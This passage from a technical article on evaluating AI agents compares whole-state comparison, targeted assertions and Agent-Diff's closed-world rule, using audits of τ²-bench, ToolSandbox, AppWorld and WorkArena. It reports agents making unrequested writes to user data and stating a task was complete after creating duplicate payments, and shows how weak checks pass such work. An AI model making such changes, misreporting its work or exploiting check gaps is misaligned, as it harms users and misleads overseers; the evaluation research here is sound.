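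An exception can also be narrower than a whole field. Styles and Miller kept the filename in the comparison of charts, but their scoring accepts either of the two end dates that give the same chart. A chart that ends a month early still fails.

### Normalised values and unordered rows

Normalising means converting values to a common form before comparing them. A program can remove extra spaces, write all dates in the same way, turn the text "40" into the number 40, or treat two numbers as equal if they are close enough. The agent no longer fails for a difference in notation, but the program also can't detect any real difference that the conversion removes. For example, ignoring capital letters is fine for city names, but it would make two different passwords match if they differed only in capitalisation.

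The right tolerance for numbers depends on what they measure. Anthropic found that the scoring program of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after several fixes to the tasks and grading and a switch to a less restrictive agent setup, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rounding. A 1% tolerance would be too loose for a refund, since it would accept €39.60 instead of €40. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which describes a system for generating agent training tasks, allows a difference of 0.0001 when comparing tool-call arguments, which is small enough to catch a missing cent.

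Styles and Miller fixed the line breaks in WorkBench by correcting the prompt, and they kept the strict comparison. Normalising would have been the wrong repair, because a program that converted every "\n" to a real line break before comparing would also have passed an email that reached its recipient with stray backslashes in the text.

To make a comparison independent of row order, a program can sort both tables the same way before comparing them, but it must keep repeated rows. A common shortcut is to turn each table into a set, which drops repeated rows because it holds each distinct item only once. If the shop's refund rows have no identifier, or the comparison ignores it, the two refunds in run D become one, and the check passes even though the customer gets €80 for a €40 kettle. The program should still compare some lists in order, such as a playlist or a queue of support tickets.

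### Several reference states or a tighter instruction

When an instruction allows different results, the task's author can accept more than one reference state. Cuadron and colleagues do this by listing several valid sequences of actions for a task, any of which a run can match. The comparison stays strict everywhere else. An agent may choose either pair of second-cheapest flights, but it still fails if it changes another customer's booking.

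Listing every acceptable final state quickly becomes a lot of work, however, because independent choices multiply. A task with five independent choices of two options each has 32 acceptable final states. An author could avoid listing them all by accepting a set of values for each field, but such a check can accept incorrect states when the choices depend on each other. If one flight costs €200 and the other €210, the payment has to match the flight, and a check that accepts either flight with either payment would pass an agent that charged the wrong price.

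Each state on the list of accepted states also needs a justification. For one airline booking, Cuadron and colleagues accept zero, three, six or nine checked bags because the policy allows bags to be added. The bags are free in all four versions. Still, if the customer never mentioned luggage, nine bags would be an unrequested change, which a strict comparison with the original reference of zero would have caught.

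The alternative is to rewrite the instruction so that only one result is acceptable. The customer now says which credit card to use, or what to do if two flights cost the same. Anthropic's test for a good task is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a run. Anthropic also advises task writers to suspect a flaw in the task if a strong model fails all of many attempts.

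A tighter instruction keeps the check just as strict but changes what the task measures. Real customers do say "the credit card" when they have two, and a good agent asks which one they mean. If the customer volunteers the last four digits at the start, the benchmark no longer tests whether the agent asks. A better solution is to include the digits in the simulated customer's instructions but have the customer reveal them only when asked. An agent that guesses can then still fail, while one that asks always gets the answer that matches the reference.

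### Comparing changes and allowing extra ones

*AgentSkiller* loosens the comparison in another way. To avoid false fails from random identifiers, its program compares the agent's changes to the start state with the reference solution's changes, instead of comparing the two final states. Listing changes isn't enough on its own, because a new row is listed with its random identifier, which the program still has to ignore or match.

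The more important difference is that *AgentSkiller* requires all the changes in the reference but permits additional ones classified as valid. This helps an agent that saves a harmless draft along the way, but the program must then distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones. If it accepted every addition, it would check only the required changes, as a list of assertions about them would, and it would pass run B, where the agent refunded the kettle but also changed another customer's address.

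## Checking only the fields the task is about

With targeted assertions, the author writes down what the task requires instead of building a reference state.

### From an instruction to a list of conditions

Suppose a user asks an office agent to move Thursday's budget review to Friday afternoon, keep the same attendees and book a room for at least eight people. The review lasts an hour, its calendar ID is 17, and its attendees are Ana, Ben and Chloe. The author can write the check in four steps.

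1. List what the instruction requires: a day, a time of day, the attendees and a room size.
2. Turn each requirement into a condition on one field of one record.
3. Decide whether the field must have one exact value or may take any value from a set or range.
4. Pass the run only if every condition holds.

In pseudocode, the result could look like this:

```
review = the event with identifier 17

require review.day = Friday
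require review.start is between 13:00 and 16:00
require review.attendees = {Ana, Ben, Chloe}, in any order
require seats(review.room) >= 8
```

The user left the exact time open, so the check accepts a range of start times. The 16:00 limit is based on the author's assumption that the afternoon ends at 17:00. If events can start every half hour and four of the office's rooms are large enough, the check accepts 7 × 4 = 28 combinations of time and room. With whole-state comparison, the author would need a reference state for each combination.

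*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful rule for the third step. In this system, a language model writes outcome checks and is prompted to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones. If the user had asked for 14:00, only an exact comparison would do that.

The fourth step is a product, which Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, write in roughly this form:

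*C*(*s*) = *g*₁(*s*) × *g*₂(*s*) × … × *g*ₘ(*s*)

Each *g* is 1 if its condition holds in the state *s* and 0 if it doesn't, so a single unmet condition makes the whole product 0. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark of structural engineering tasks, uses the same product and counts a condition as failed if the program can't evaluate it, for instance because a result file is missing. If the program skipped such conditions, an agent could pass because its work had crashed.

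### Telecom support in τ²-bench

τ²-bench has both kinds of check in one framework. Barres and colleagues define five criteria for success, and each task specifies which of them apply.

| Criterion | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Database check | The final database equals the reference state |
| Status assertions | Specific conditions hold in the final state |
| Natural-language assertions | Statements about the conversation are true |
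| Communication check | The agent's replies contain the required strings |
| Action matching | The run contains every tool call in the expected solution |

In the telecom tasks, unlike the shop and airline tasks, only the status assertions count, according to the paper.

The telecom tasks also differ in that the simulated customer does some of the work, using 30 tools to inspect and change their phone. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records but can't operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

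In one task, a customer complains that his phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, a program turns on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card. The expected solution is for the customer to turn off airplane mode and reseat the card. The check is a single assertion that the phone's service status is "connected".

One assertion is enough for two faults because the service status depends on both. In a sample conversation in the paper, Smith turns off airplane mode but still has no signal, and the phone connects only after he reseats the SIM card. Barres and colleagues automatically verify that each generated task is solved only after the whole expected solution has been applied. An agent that does nothing or repairs only one of the faults therefore fails. One assertion isn't enough to check a refund, because the refund and the order status are separate fields and either can be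 right while the other is wrong.

Barres and colleagues built the tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, functions that fix it and assertions that test whether the phone works again. They generated 2,285 tasks by taking at most one fault from each of 15 groups, then chose 114 for the benchmark.

Many final states of the phone can be acceptable. While looking for the fault, an agent might ask the customer to turn on Wi-Fi or try another network mode, and the customer might leave the setting that way. The phone works, but comparing its whole state with the state after only the two expected repairs would fail the agent, even if the simulated customer had changed the setting by mistake. Human reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 8 of 50 telecom conversations.

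The developers give other reasons for their design. Barres and colleagues emphasise that the program can prove the generated tasks correct and that nobody has to write them by hand. Sierra adds in its announcement of τ²-bench that every completed task leaves a "measurable footprint", such as a changed setting or a resolved error, so a program can judge it without subjective grading. Both advantages would also apply to a comparison with a generated reference state, so the better argument for assertions is probably that they tolerate different final states.

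Other descriptions of the telecom scoring differ slightly from the paper's. *Tau3 Bench*, an unsigned guide to the benchmark's code, reports that tasks with an unfixable fault, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN, also require the agent to transfer the customer to a human. The extra criterion makes sense because the phone stays broken whether the agent transfers the customer or does nothing. Inspect Evals describes its own version as requiring the correct tool calls as well as the right final state, which could fail an agent that found an unexpected repair. If that rule is stricter in practice, it had little effect on GPT-5, which scored 93.9% on the Inspect Evals version and 95.8% on the official leaderboard, a difference smaller than the standard error.

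### How half-done work passes

A list of assertions can pass half-done work because a requirement has no condition or because a condition tests too little of it.

The check for the budget review doesn't test whether the room is free. The user didn't mention this because it's obvious that a meeting needs a free room. But if the calendar allows double bookings, an agent that puts the review in an occupied room will pass. Zhang and colleagues point out that many such requirements are in a company's policy and not in the task. A refund, for example, may require the customer's confirmation beforehand and a report afterwards. Their system lets the model that writes the check search for such requirements in a library of 19,603 rules, mostly about finance and law.

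Task authors can also miss something the user did ask for. In a shop task from τ²-bench, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making either return. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that the run passed because the expected database was unchanged and no other criterion required the returns. A list of assertions that omitted the returns would have missed the failure too, because both methods need someone to specify them.

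A review of the task can reveal such gaps if it matches each requirement to a condition and each condition to a requirement. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, did this for the 283 goals in its 48 tasks. In one task, the check graded a budget summary that was missing from the task's structured list of outputs, so an agent that relied on the list would have failed for leaving the summary out.

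Even when every requirement has a condition, the condition may test only that a record exists. For example, "There is a budget review on Friday" is true even if the review is at 8:00 and has no attendees. *LiveUIBench* (2026), which tests applications that agents build, requires a priority change to set the requested value on the intended record. A confirmation message is not enough, because it shows only that the interface responded. Finding the record after the application restarts shows that the change was saved, but the value could still be wrong.

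A record can also have the right content but the wrong status. If the calendar saves the review as a draft, its day, time, attendees and room may all be correct although nobody has received an invitation. The four conditions don't test the status, so the run passes. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate web interfaces, guards against this in a task about filtering a table of invoices. The filter must select late payments in euros and be on the invoices table, not a neighbouring one, and the agent must have clicked that table's "Apply" button. Each task also lists almost correct states that the check must reject.

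A condition on a list can miss errors if it tests only that the expected items are present and not that there are no others. If the author had required only that Ana, Ben and Chloe be among the attendees, an agent that invited the whole company would have passed. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) found this mistake in two programs that were supposed to confirm a one-to-one match between tool calls and results. Both tested whether every call had a result, but not whether every result had a call.

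Zhang and colleagues measured how often nearly correct work passes the official checks of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks. They altered each task's expected solution by either removing one step or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. In 89 of the 146 tasks, the check rejected all the altered solutions. In another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but it caught only 53% of the altered solutions on average. In the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the expected solution changes nothing in the database. Most of these tasks use database comparison, so the figures aren't an error rate for assertions. But they show that a check can fail an agent that does nothing and still pass work with a missing step or a wrong argument.

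### Conditions that are too strict

Assertions can also fail correct work if they accept only one way of doing the task or one wording. The check for the budget review looks up event 17. An agent could instead delete that event and create a new one on Friday with the same attendees. The new event would have a different identifier, so the check would fail the agent even though the user sees the calendar they asked for.

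The author could instead look for an event called "Budget review" on Friday. That check accepts both routes, but it also passes an agent that copies the event to Friday and leaves the original on Thursday. The check must then also confirm that no budget review remains on Thursday.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models make such mistakes when they write checks. In one shop task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that used a list of keywords to identify the office items in an order. The list didn't include "headphones", so the check counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions. In a banking task, the model's list of permitted tools left out a lookup tool that changes nothing and that the task allows, so that check also rejected all nine correct solutions. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't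 show how common the mistakes are.

A condition can also test the right field against the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues describe a check for an airline task in which a customer with silver status books a basic economy ticket and wants to use her free baggage allowance. The model writing the check inferred the allowance from earlier bookings in the database. None of the basic economy bookings had bags, so it concluded that the allowance was zero. The airline's policy allows her one bag, so the check rejected a correct booking.

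Human authors add unjustified conditions too. In a Terminal-Bench task about making a database query faster, the check required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instruction. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists the task among 28 that needed repair. The author may have wanted to protect the data from unrequested changes, but an agent told to make the query faster could reasonably add an index, which would change the file.

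To find such conditions, Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition back to the instruction, the tool descriptions or the rules of the environment. They also recommend running the check on correct solutions that differ in something the task leaves open. For the budget review, the check's author could try a later start, another large room, and an event that the agent deleted and recreated. Testing only the solution the author had in mind would miss the problem with the identifier. Yin and colleagues did not test how well this advice works.

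### Partial credit and forbidden events in ToolSandbox

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, combine conditions on what must happen with conditions on what must not. Their benchmark has 1,032 scenarios for an assistant that uses tools such as contacts, messages and reminders. The author of a scenario lists milestones, which are events that must occur during the run. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile connection is off. It has four milestones:

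- The settings database shows that the mobile connection is on.
- The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
- After both of these, the agent calls the tool for sending messages with the right arguments.
- The message database then contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The connection and the contact search can come in either order. A program scores how similar each milestone is to each moment of the run, from 0 to 1, and looks for the best match that respects the required order. For the last milestone, it multiplies the fields' similarities and takes a root (the geometric mean). A wrong phone number has a similarity of 0, so it reduces the whole milestone's score to 0 however good the text is.

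The author can also list forbidden events, which Lu and colleagues call minefields. The final score is

score = *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average similarity over all the milestones, and *n* is 1 if no forbidden event occurred and 0 otherwise.

The average gives partial credit on purpose. If an agent turns on the connection and finds the contact but runs out of turns, its score shows the developer how far it got. Unlike a pass that an assertion list gives to half-done work by mistake, a score of 0.5 doesn't imply that the message was sent.

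Partial credit becomes a false pass if someone later sets the threshold for success too low. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier paper in counting a ToolSandbox scenario as a success when its score exceeds 0.55. Suppose the phone is also in low battery mode, and the agent must reach a fifth milestone by turning that mode off before it can turn on the connection. An agent that turns off low battery mode, turns on the connection, finds the contact and then stops reaches three of the five milestones. If the other two score 0, the scenario's score is 0.6, and the run counts as a success although the agent never sent the message.

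*MAC-Bench* reports a separate result for each of the two meanings. One measures how many goals the agents completed, and the other, full resolution, also requires that they preserved what they were not supposed to change.

Lu and colleagues use forbidden events mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool for finding it. It should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times, because it would have to make up one of them. GPT-4 called the tool and scored 0.

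An agent can do well on the impossible tasks because it does very little, as with refusals in τ-bench. Mistral 7B, a small model that often failed to call tools, averaged 76.8 out of 100 on these tasks, while GPT-4o averaged 42.0. Over the whole benchmark, Mistral scored 29.8 and GPT-4o scored 73.0. Lu and colleagues call the weak models' high scores on the impossible tasks a side effect, not a positive result.

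An author can also forbid harmful changes, such as leaving a second budget review on Thursday. But this catches only the harms the author thought of. To free up Friday afternoon, an agent might cancel Ana's dentist appointment or move another team out of the room, and each would need its own rule. The list would have to cover every harmful write the tools allow, in any record, and a new tool would add to it.

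ToolSandbox has a broader condition that tests whether anything in a chosen database changed between two milestones. The author only has to choose which database to protect and when, without predicting the changes. In the budget review, this would work well for the contacts, which the agent has no reason to edit, but less well for the calendar, where the agent has to change one event and leave the others alone.

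## Unrequested changes that field checks let through

AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, has a broad condition much like the one that would protect the contacts in the budget review. Its tests check which database tables changed, so they can fail an agent that edits a table the task doesn't involve. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on agents' tools and skills, describes AppWorld as testing for collateral changes as well as for the goal. But a test also needs to distinguish requested changes from extra ones within the tables that the agent must change. Abrich audited AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, to find out whether their checks do this.

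### Planting one error in a correct run

The audit adapts mutation testing, in which programmers put deliberate faults into a program to see whether its tests notice them. Here a correct run takes the place of the program, and the benchmark's check takes the place of the tests. For each task, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Replay the benchmark's own solution from a fresh start state and confirm that the check passes it.
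2. Make one change to that solution, such as leaving out a write or repeating one.
3. Carry out the changed solution through the benchmark's normal actions.
4. Read the resulting state with a separate program.
5. Run the benchmark's own check, unmodified.

Abrich counts a pass as a confirmed false pass only if the fourth step shows the planted error in the stored data. Without this step, the audit would overcount false passes, because some planted errors have no effect on the data. For example, liking a song twice may leave the same data as liking it once.

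The fourth step uses different evidence in each benchmark. In AppWorld, the separate program counts how many rows the run added, updated or removed in each table and compares these counts with the correct run's. In WorkArena, the program reads the saved record and compares the values of the requested fields and the extra field. No language model takes part in the audit, so the results don't depend on how well an agent works.

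AppWorld has nine apps, 457 functions for the agent to call and about 100 simulated users (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Explore More, Drift Less*). A task counts as complete only if the final state passes all its tests. Abrich used 48 AppWorld tasks that require a change to the data, from 16 templates with three variants each. Abrich also used 39 WorkArena tasks, from four templates for forms and nine for catalogue orders. These tasks take place on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle things like IT problems and equipment orders.

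### Missing work fails and extra work often passes

| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs graded | Passed | Confirmed false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 39 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Of the 168 AppWorld runs, 48 claimed success without writing anything, 48 left out the last write, 39 stopped after the first of several similar writes, and 33 wrote one wrong value. AppWorld's tests rejected all of them. The WorkArena runs claimed to have placed an order when they hadn't, left a form unsubmitted, or skipped a required field. Nine of the runs that skipped a field passed. The check was right to pass them because the form's default was already the value the user wanted, so the saved record was correct.

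None of the WorkArena edits wrote a wrong value into a requested field, but another part of the audit tested something similar. Abrich graded correct runs with the check for a task that differed in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient. The checks in the two benchmarks rejected all 118 runs, 75 of them in WorkArena.

These checks therefore test the requested work well, unlike many of the τ²-bench checks that Zhang and colleagues examined.

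### How a second payment request passes

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests on Venmo, a payment app, to the coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. The edited run sends the last one twice, so one coworker gets two requests and two notifications. Both runs pass all four of the task's tests.

One of these tests compares the new requests with the expected shares. It first puts the requests into a dictionary, a data structure that stores one value under each key, and uses the receiver as the key. Suppose Ana owes €20, Ben €25 and Chloe €30, and the agent asks Chloe twice:

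```
new requests:  Ana €20, Ben €25, Chloe €30, Chloe €30
dictionary:    Ana €20, Ben €25, Chloe €30
expected:      Ana €20, Ben €25, Chloe €30
```

The second request to Chloe is dropped before the comparison, and the other tests don't catch it. The correct run also adds requests and notifications, so the duplicate changes no additional tables. Another test would detect if an existing request were edited or deleted, but the duplicate does neither.

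The dictionary may hide mistakes worse than a duplicate request. In most programming languages, a later entry overwrites an earlier one with the same key. If AppWorld's dictionary works this way, an agent could ask Chloe for €300 by mistake, then send a second request for €30, and pass the test with both requests still open. This is an inference from the description of the test, and Abrich did not plant such an error.

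The other template with a gap asks the agent to add songs to a music queue. Its test compares sets of songs, so it can't distinguish a song queued twice from a song queued once. A set comparison would likewise treat the two refunds in run D as one.

AppWorld's tests caught the repeat in three other templates, rejecting the edited run when it sent the same text message twice, transferred money twice or compressed a folder twice. In the remaining 11 templates, which involve actions like liking a song, following an artist or moving a file, the repeated call added no write to the counts. These templates account for the other 33 passes, which are probably harmless. Abrich leaves them unconfirmed because the counts don't show whether the values are the same.

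The six false passes are also weaker evidence than six independent failures would be, because the three variants of each template share their tests and always got the same verdict in this part of the audit. Counting by template is more accurate, and by that count the tests missed the duplicate in two of the five templates where repeating the write added something.

### Counting the new records

Abrich repaired copies of the tests by adding one count assertion per template, which checks that the agent added exactly the expected number of records. The dinner assertion requires exactly one new payment request per coworker who still owes money, and the music assertion requires the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs the user asked for. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

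The count works because the original test stays in place. If three coworkers owe money, the dictionary shows that each has at least one new request, and the count shows three new requests in total, so each coworker must have exactly one. The count alone would pass an agent that sent all three requests to Ana.

AppWorld's guide for task writers already recommends this kind of count, so the two templates seem to be oversights. They still show a weakness of targeted assertions. Each template needs its own count, and an author who forgets one gets no warning, because every correct run still passes.

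A count assertion can also cause false fails if a task allows different numbers of records. An agent told to inform three colleagues could send three emails or one email to all three, and a test that requires three new emails would reject the single email. The payment and queue tasks don't have this problem because their instructions determine the number of records.

Abrich applied the repaired tests to 17 older runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on four of the six tasks, to see whether they reject acceptable work by real agents. The original tests had passed 13 of these runs, and the repaired tests passed the same 13. Twelve had made the same change as the correct run, so the result is little evidence of how the repaired tests treat unusual but valid solutions.

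In the remaining run, the agent queued the songs and also started playing music, which the user hadn't asked for. The run still passed both versions of the tests. The error is small, but nobody planted it. The count assertion couldn't have caught it because the queue had the right number of songs.

### A warning that disappears with the page

WorkArena checks for unrequested changes to a form, but it can lose the record of them. The check compares the saved values of the fields named in the task with the values the user wanted. For all other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag when one of them changes, and it rejects any run whose flag is set. The flag exists only in the page, so it can be lost when submitting the form loads a new page.

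In the main experiment, one run of each pair filled in a field that the task didn't mention, such as the category of an incident report, and the other filled in only the requested fields. Abrich ran the check once, after the agent's script had submitted the form. In all 36 pairs that ran properly, the first run's saved record contained the extra value, and the check passed both runs.

A single check after submission is a realistic setting, but not the only one. BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena's tasks, calls the check after every step, and a step can contain several actions. If an agent fills in the last field and submits the form in one step, the check runs only on the new page. If the agent takes one action per step, the check may detect the flag before the page disappears. Abrich tested the second case by calling the check after each field.

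| Kind of extra field | Agent fills it in first | Agent fills it in last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-down list (4 fields) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Text, or a link to another record (8 fields) | Rejected | Passed (false pass) |

The likely reason is that a browser reports a new choice in a drop-down list immediately but reports new text only when the user leaves the field. If the agent enters the extra text first, moving to the next field turns on the flag, and the check rejects the run. If the agent enters the text last, it leaves the field only by clicking the button that submits the form. This turns on the flag just before the browser leaves the page, too late for the check to read it.

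This explanation doesn't cover two runs that changed the category field. In both, the flag survived submission and the check rejected the run. Abrich has no explanation for them.

The script watches for an event in the page instead of reading the result, so two agents can save the same record and get different verdicts if they fill in the fields in a different order. In a repaired copy, Abrich kept the flag in browser storage that outlasts the page. The copy rejected all 12 runs with an extra value and passed all 12 correct ones. Abrich also suggests, but did not test, comparing the record's other fields with their default values after submission. The order of the fields would then no longer matter.

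The script protects only the form. Abrich cites a July 2026 report on WorkArena's GitHub page about the tasks where the agent must delete a record. The user who posted it concluded from reading the code that the check would also accept the deletion of unrelated records.

### What a whole-state comparison would have done

Abrich suggests that one comparison of the whole end state could replace the assertions, but did not run one. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from what each run stored, assuming that the comparison ignores fields such as identifiers and timestamps.

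| Runs | Acceptable? | Benchmark's check | Whole-state comparison (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 repeated AppWorld writes in the two templates with a gap | No | Pass (false pass) | Fail |
| 9 repeated AppWorld writes in three other templates | No | Fail | Fail |
| 33 repeated AppWorld writes that added nothing to the counts | Probably | Pass | Probably pass |
| 36 WorkArena forms with an extra value | No | Pass (false pass) | Fail |
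| 9 WorkArena forms where the default was already right | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| 12 older agent runs with the same change as the correct run | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| 1 older agent run that started the music | No | Pass (false pass) | Fail |

Whole-state comparison would have caught all 43 false passes, including the one with the music, without anyone having to anticipate duplicates, form fields or playback. It would probably not have caused a false fail on any of these runs. But these runs are an easy test, because nearly all the acceptable ones copy the benchmark's own solution or make the same change. The table includes no agent that solved a task in an unusual way, and whole-state comparison tends to go wrong on such solutions.

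In the queue task, for example, if the user doesn't care about the order of the songs, agents can add them in any order, and a comparison that includes positions would fail most of these agents. Sorting the songs before comparing them would avoid this false fail and still catch the repeated song.

WorkArena's tasks ran on a shared ServiceNow installation, where other people can change data while an agent is working. Comparing the entire database could therefore fail a correct run because someone else placed an order. To avoid this, the evaluator would need a private copy or would have to compare only the records that the agent's own account had changed.

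### What the audit leaves open

Abrich designed all the edits after reading the code of the checks. This is a good way to find gaps, but the contrast between missing work and extra work partly reflects where Abrich looked. Someone who searched just as hard for an omission that AppWorld's tests overlook might find one. The only unrequested change tested in AppWorld was a repeat of the last write, so the audit doesn't show what happens if an agent edits an unrelated record in a table that the task requires it to change.

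The 36 out of 36 result on WorkArena covers only 12 fields on two of the four forms, and Abrich had already seen the check pass runs with these fields in an earlier experiment. Abrich had scheduled 84 pairs of runs, but 48 gave no usable result. In 27 of those, WorkArena generated a new serial number for each copy of a task, so the audit could not hold the expected values fixed. In the other 21, the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled, so the run could not fill it in.

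Abrich has an interest in the problem, as the head of a company whose software includes tools for checking whether an automated action had its intended effect. But the code and evidence are public, and most of the findings follow from mechanisms that others can verify.

*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, another 2026 audit, reached a more favourable result for AppWorld. It compares benchmarks' verdicts with the stored records of the runs. In a sample of 300 AppWorld runs, the records supported all 220 reported successes. It also found 24 conflicts between the verdict and the records in the shop tasks of τ³-bench.

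The two findings about AppWorld are compatible. The second audit checks whether the evidence supports success as the benchmark defines it. That definition doesn't specify the number of requests, so a duplicate payment request doesn't contradict it. According to the audit's summary, stricter layers of checking still expose blind spots in AppWorld's tests.

A third study, which Abrich describes as a preprint that Sun posted in August 2026, looked for the same kind of gap. Sun took correct final states from τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, made a harmful change directly to each, and ran the official checks on the results. The checks rejected 100 of the 110 changed states. The ten that passed were all from ToolSandbox and all contained collateral changes, meaning changes to data outside the task.

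This fits the design of ToolSandbox, where Lu and colleagues list events that must happen and events that must not. A change on neither list doesn't affect the score. The overall miss rate of 9% probably understates the problem, because the 110 changes also include errors in the requested work, and the checks caught all of those. Sun's AppWorld sample had no collateral changes, so its good result doesn't conflict with the duplicates Abrich found.

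### How often agents make such changes

None of these audits can show how often real agents pass when they should fail. An agent passes undeservedly only if it makes an unrequested change that the task's check doesn't detect.

AppWorld's developers released 8,190 runs by early agents in 2024, and Abrich searched them for repeated payment requests. Of the 249 runs that created a request, 29 made the same call twice, and in six of these the database ended up with two identical new requests. All 29 runs failed. In nine of them, one of the failed tests was a count assertion that already required exactly one new request. The runs come from tasks other than the ones with the gap, so they show that agents repeat payment requests but not how often agents pass despite doing so.

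Even if they do, the effect on a benchmark score would be small. The dinner template supplies 3 of the 90 tasks in AppWorld's training set. If 5% of an agent's runs on these three tasks passed with a duplicate, its score over all 90 tasks would be too high by 3/90 × 5%, or about 0.17 percentage points. There may be more gaps, because Abrich audited only 8 of the set's 30 templates. Gaps could also affect training, because developers compute rewards from the tests.

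An agent may repeat a write because a request timed out and it can't tell whether the service carried it out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, simulated this with nine recent models and services such as billing, email and support tickets. When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models looked up the data before trying again and created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they found nothing, sent another, and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li deliberately caused a fault in these runs, so normal use would produce far fewer duplicates.

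The agents rarely reported the problem. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they stated that the task was complete.

In another fault Li describes, the network delivers the agent's single request twice, and the agent receives only an ordinary success message. A count assertion would correctly fail this run, since the customer has paid twice, but the failure is weaker evidence about the agent's behavior. Li also counts a duplicate that the agent later reverses, because a customer who got a refund for a double charge was still charged twice. Both a count of the final records and a whole-state comparison could miss a reversed duplicate.

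Duplicates are only one kind of unrequested change. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised writes in 11.0% of runs on tasks that tempted them to do more than the user had asked. In one such task, the user wants a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket for that outage. A check of which tables changed would catch the comment, because replying to an email doesn't alter any tickets.

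The same check would be less useful on tasks with several similar records, where agents made unauthorised writes in 7.8% of runs. An agent that answers both the right email and a similar older one changes only the replies table, so catching the extra reply requires counting the replies. If the agent answers only the older email, the count is still correct, so the check has to test which email the reply belongs to.

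## Requiring every change to be accounted for

A count assertion catches duplicates and a flag on a form catches extra fields, but only if someone anticipated those problems. Whole-state comparison also catches changes nobody anticipated, but it fails an agent that words a ticket note differently from the expected text. A program can combine the two methods by listing everything that changed during the run, testing the requested changes with assertions that allow some variation, and failing the run if any listed change is unaccounted for.

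Agent-Diff, a benchmark that Pysklo and colleagues released in February 2026, is built around a closed-world rule. Every change must be one that the task's author either expected or explicitly chose to ignore.

### Listing what changed

The program copies every table before the agent starts and again after it stops. It matches the rows of the two copies by their primary key, the identifier that a row keeps for as long as it exists, and sorts the changes into three sets:

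- Added rows have a key that exists only in the later copy.
- Deleted rows have a key that exists only in the earlier copy.
- Modified rows have a key that exists in both copies, but at least one other value differs. The program keeps both versions.

Together, these sets make up the state difference, written Δ*S*. In run B of the refund task, where the agent also changed another customer's address, Δ*S* contains one added row (the refund) and three modified rows (the order, the ticket and the other customer's record). The rest of the shop's data doesn't appear in it.

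An ordinary database query can compute all three sets, so nobody has to write new code for each task. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own fresh copy of the database, which keeps other people's work out of the list. Like a comparison of final states, the state difference misses anything the agent changed and then changed back.

### What an assertion contains

An assertion in Agent-Diff describes an expected entry in the state difference. It has four parts.

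| Part | What it specifies | Example from the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Added, deleted or modified | Added |
| Table | Where the change belongs | Refunds |
| Field conditions | Exact values, or text that a field must contain | The item is the kettle, the amount is €40, and the card is the one used to buy it |
| Expected count | How many rows must match | 1 |

In one of the benchmark's tasks, Box, a file storage service, holds two text files about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them misfiled. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. One of the task's two assertions checks for a deleted file, and the other checks for a modified file with the new tag. The agent's searches and reads don't appear in the state difference, so they need no assertion.

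The expected count is essential for catching duplicates. In run D, the agent issued the refund twice, and both refund rows meet the field conditions. An assertion that required "at least one" such row would account for both, so the run would pass the closed-world rule. The run fails because the assertion requires exactly one. Abrich repaired AppWorld's tests the same way.

A false fail can occur when an agent gets the right result through a different type of change than the check's author expected. For example, the agent that moved the budget review deleted the event and created a new one on Friday. The state difference therefore contains a deleted row and an added row, while the author expected a modified row. The run fails unless the author has allowed for both methods.

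### The pass formula

Let *A* be the task's assertions and *F* its ignored fields, such as the time a record was last updated. Pysklo and colleagues write cover(*A*, *F*) for all the changes that an assertion explains or that involve only ignored fields. The check then computes two values:

clean = 1 if Δ*S* ∖ cover(*A*, *F*) is empty, and 0 otherwise

pass = clean × sat(*a*₁) × sat(*a*₂) × … × sat(*a*ₙ)

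The symbol ∖ means "without", so the first line tests whether any change is left after removing the explained and ignored ones. Each sat(*a*) is 1 if that assertion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second line would be an ordinary list of assertions if it didn't include the factor "clean". The sat factors test the postcondition, and "clean" tests the frame condition.

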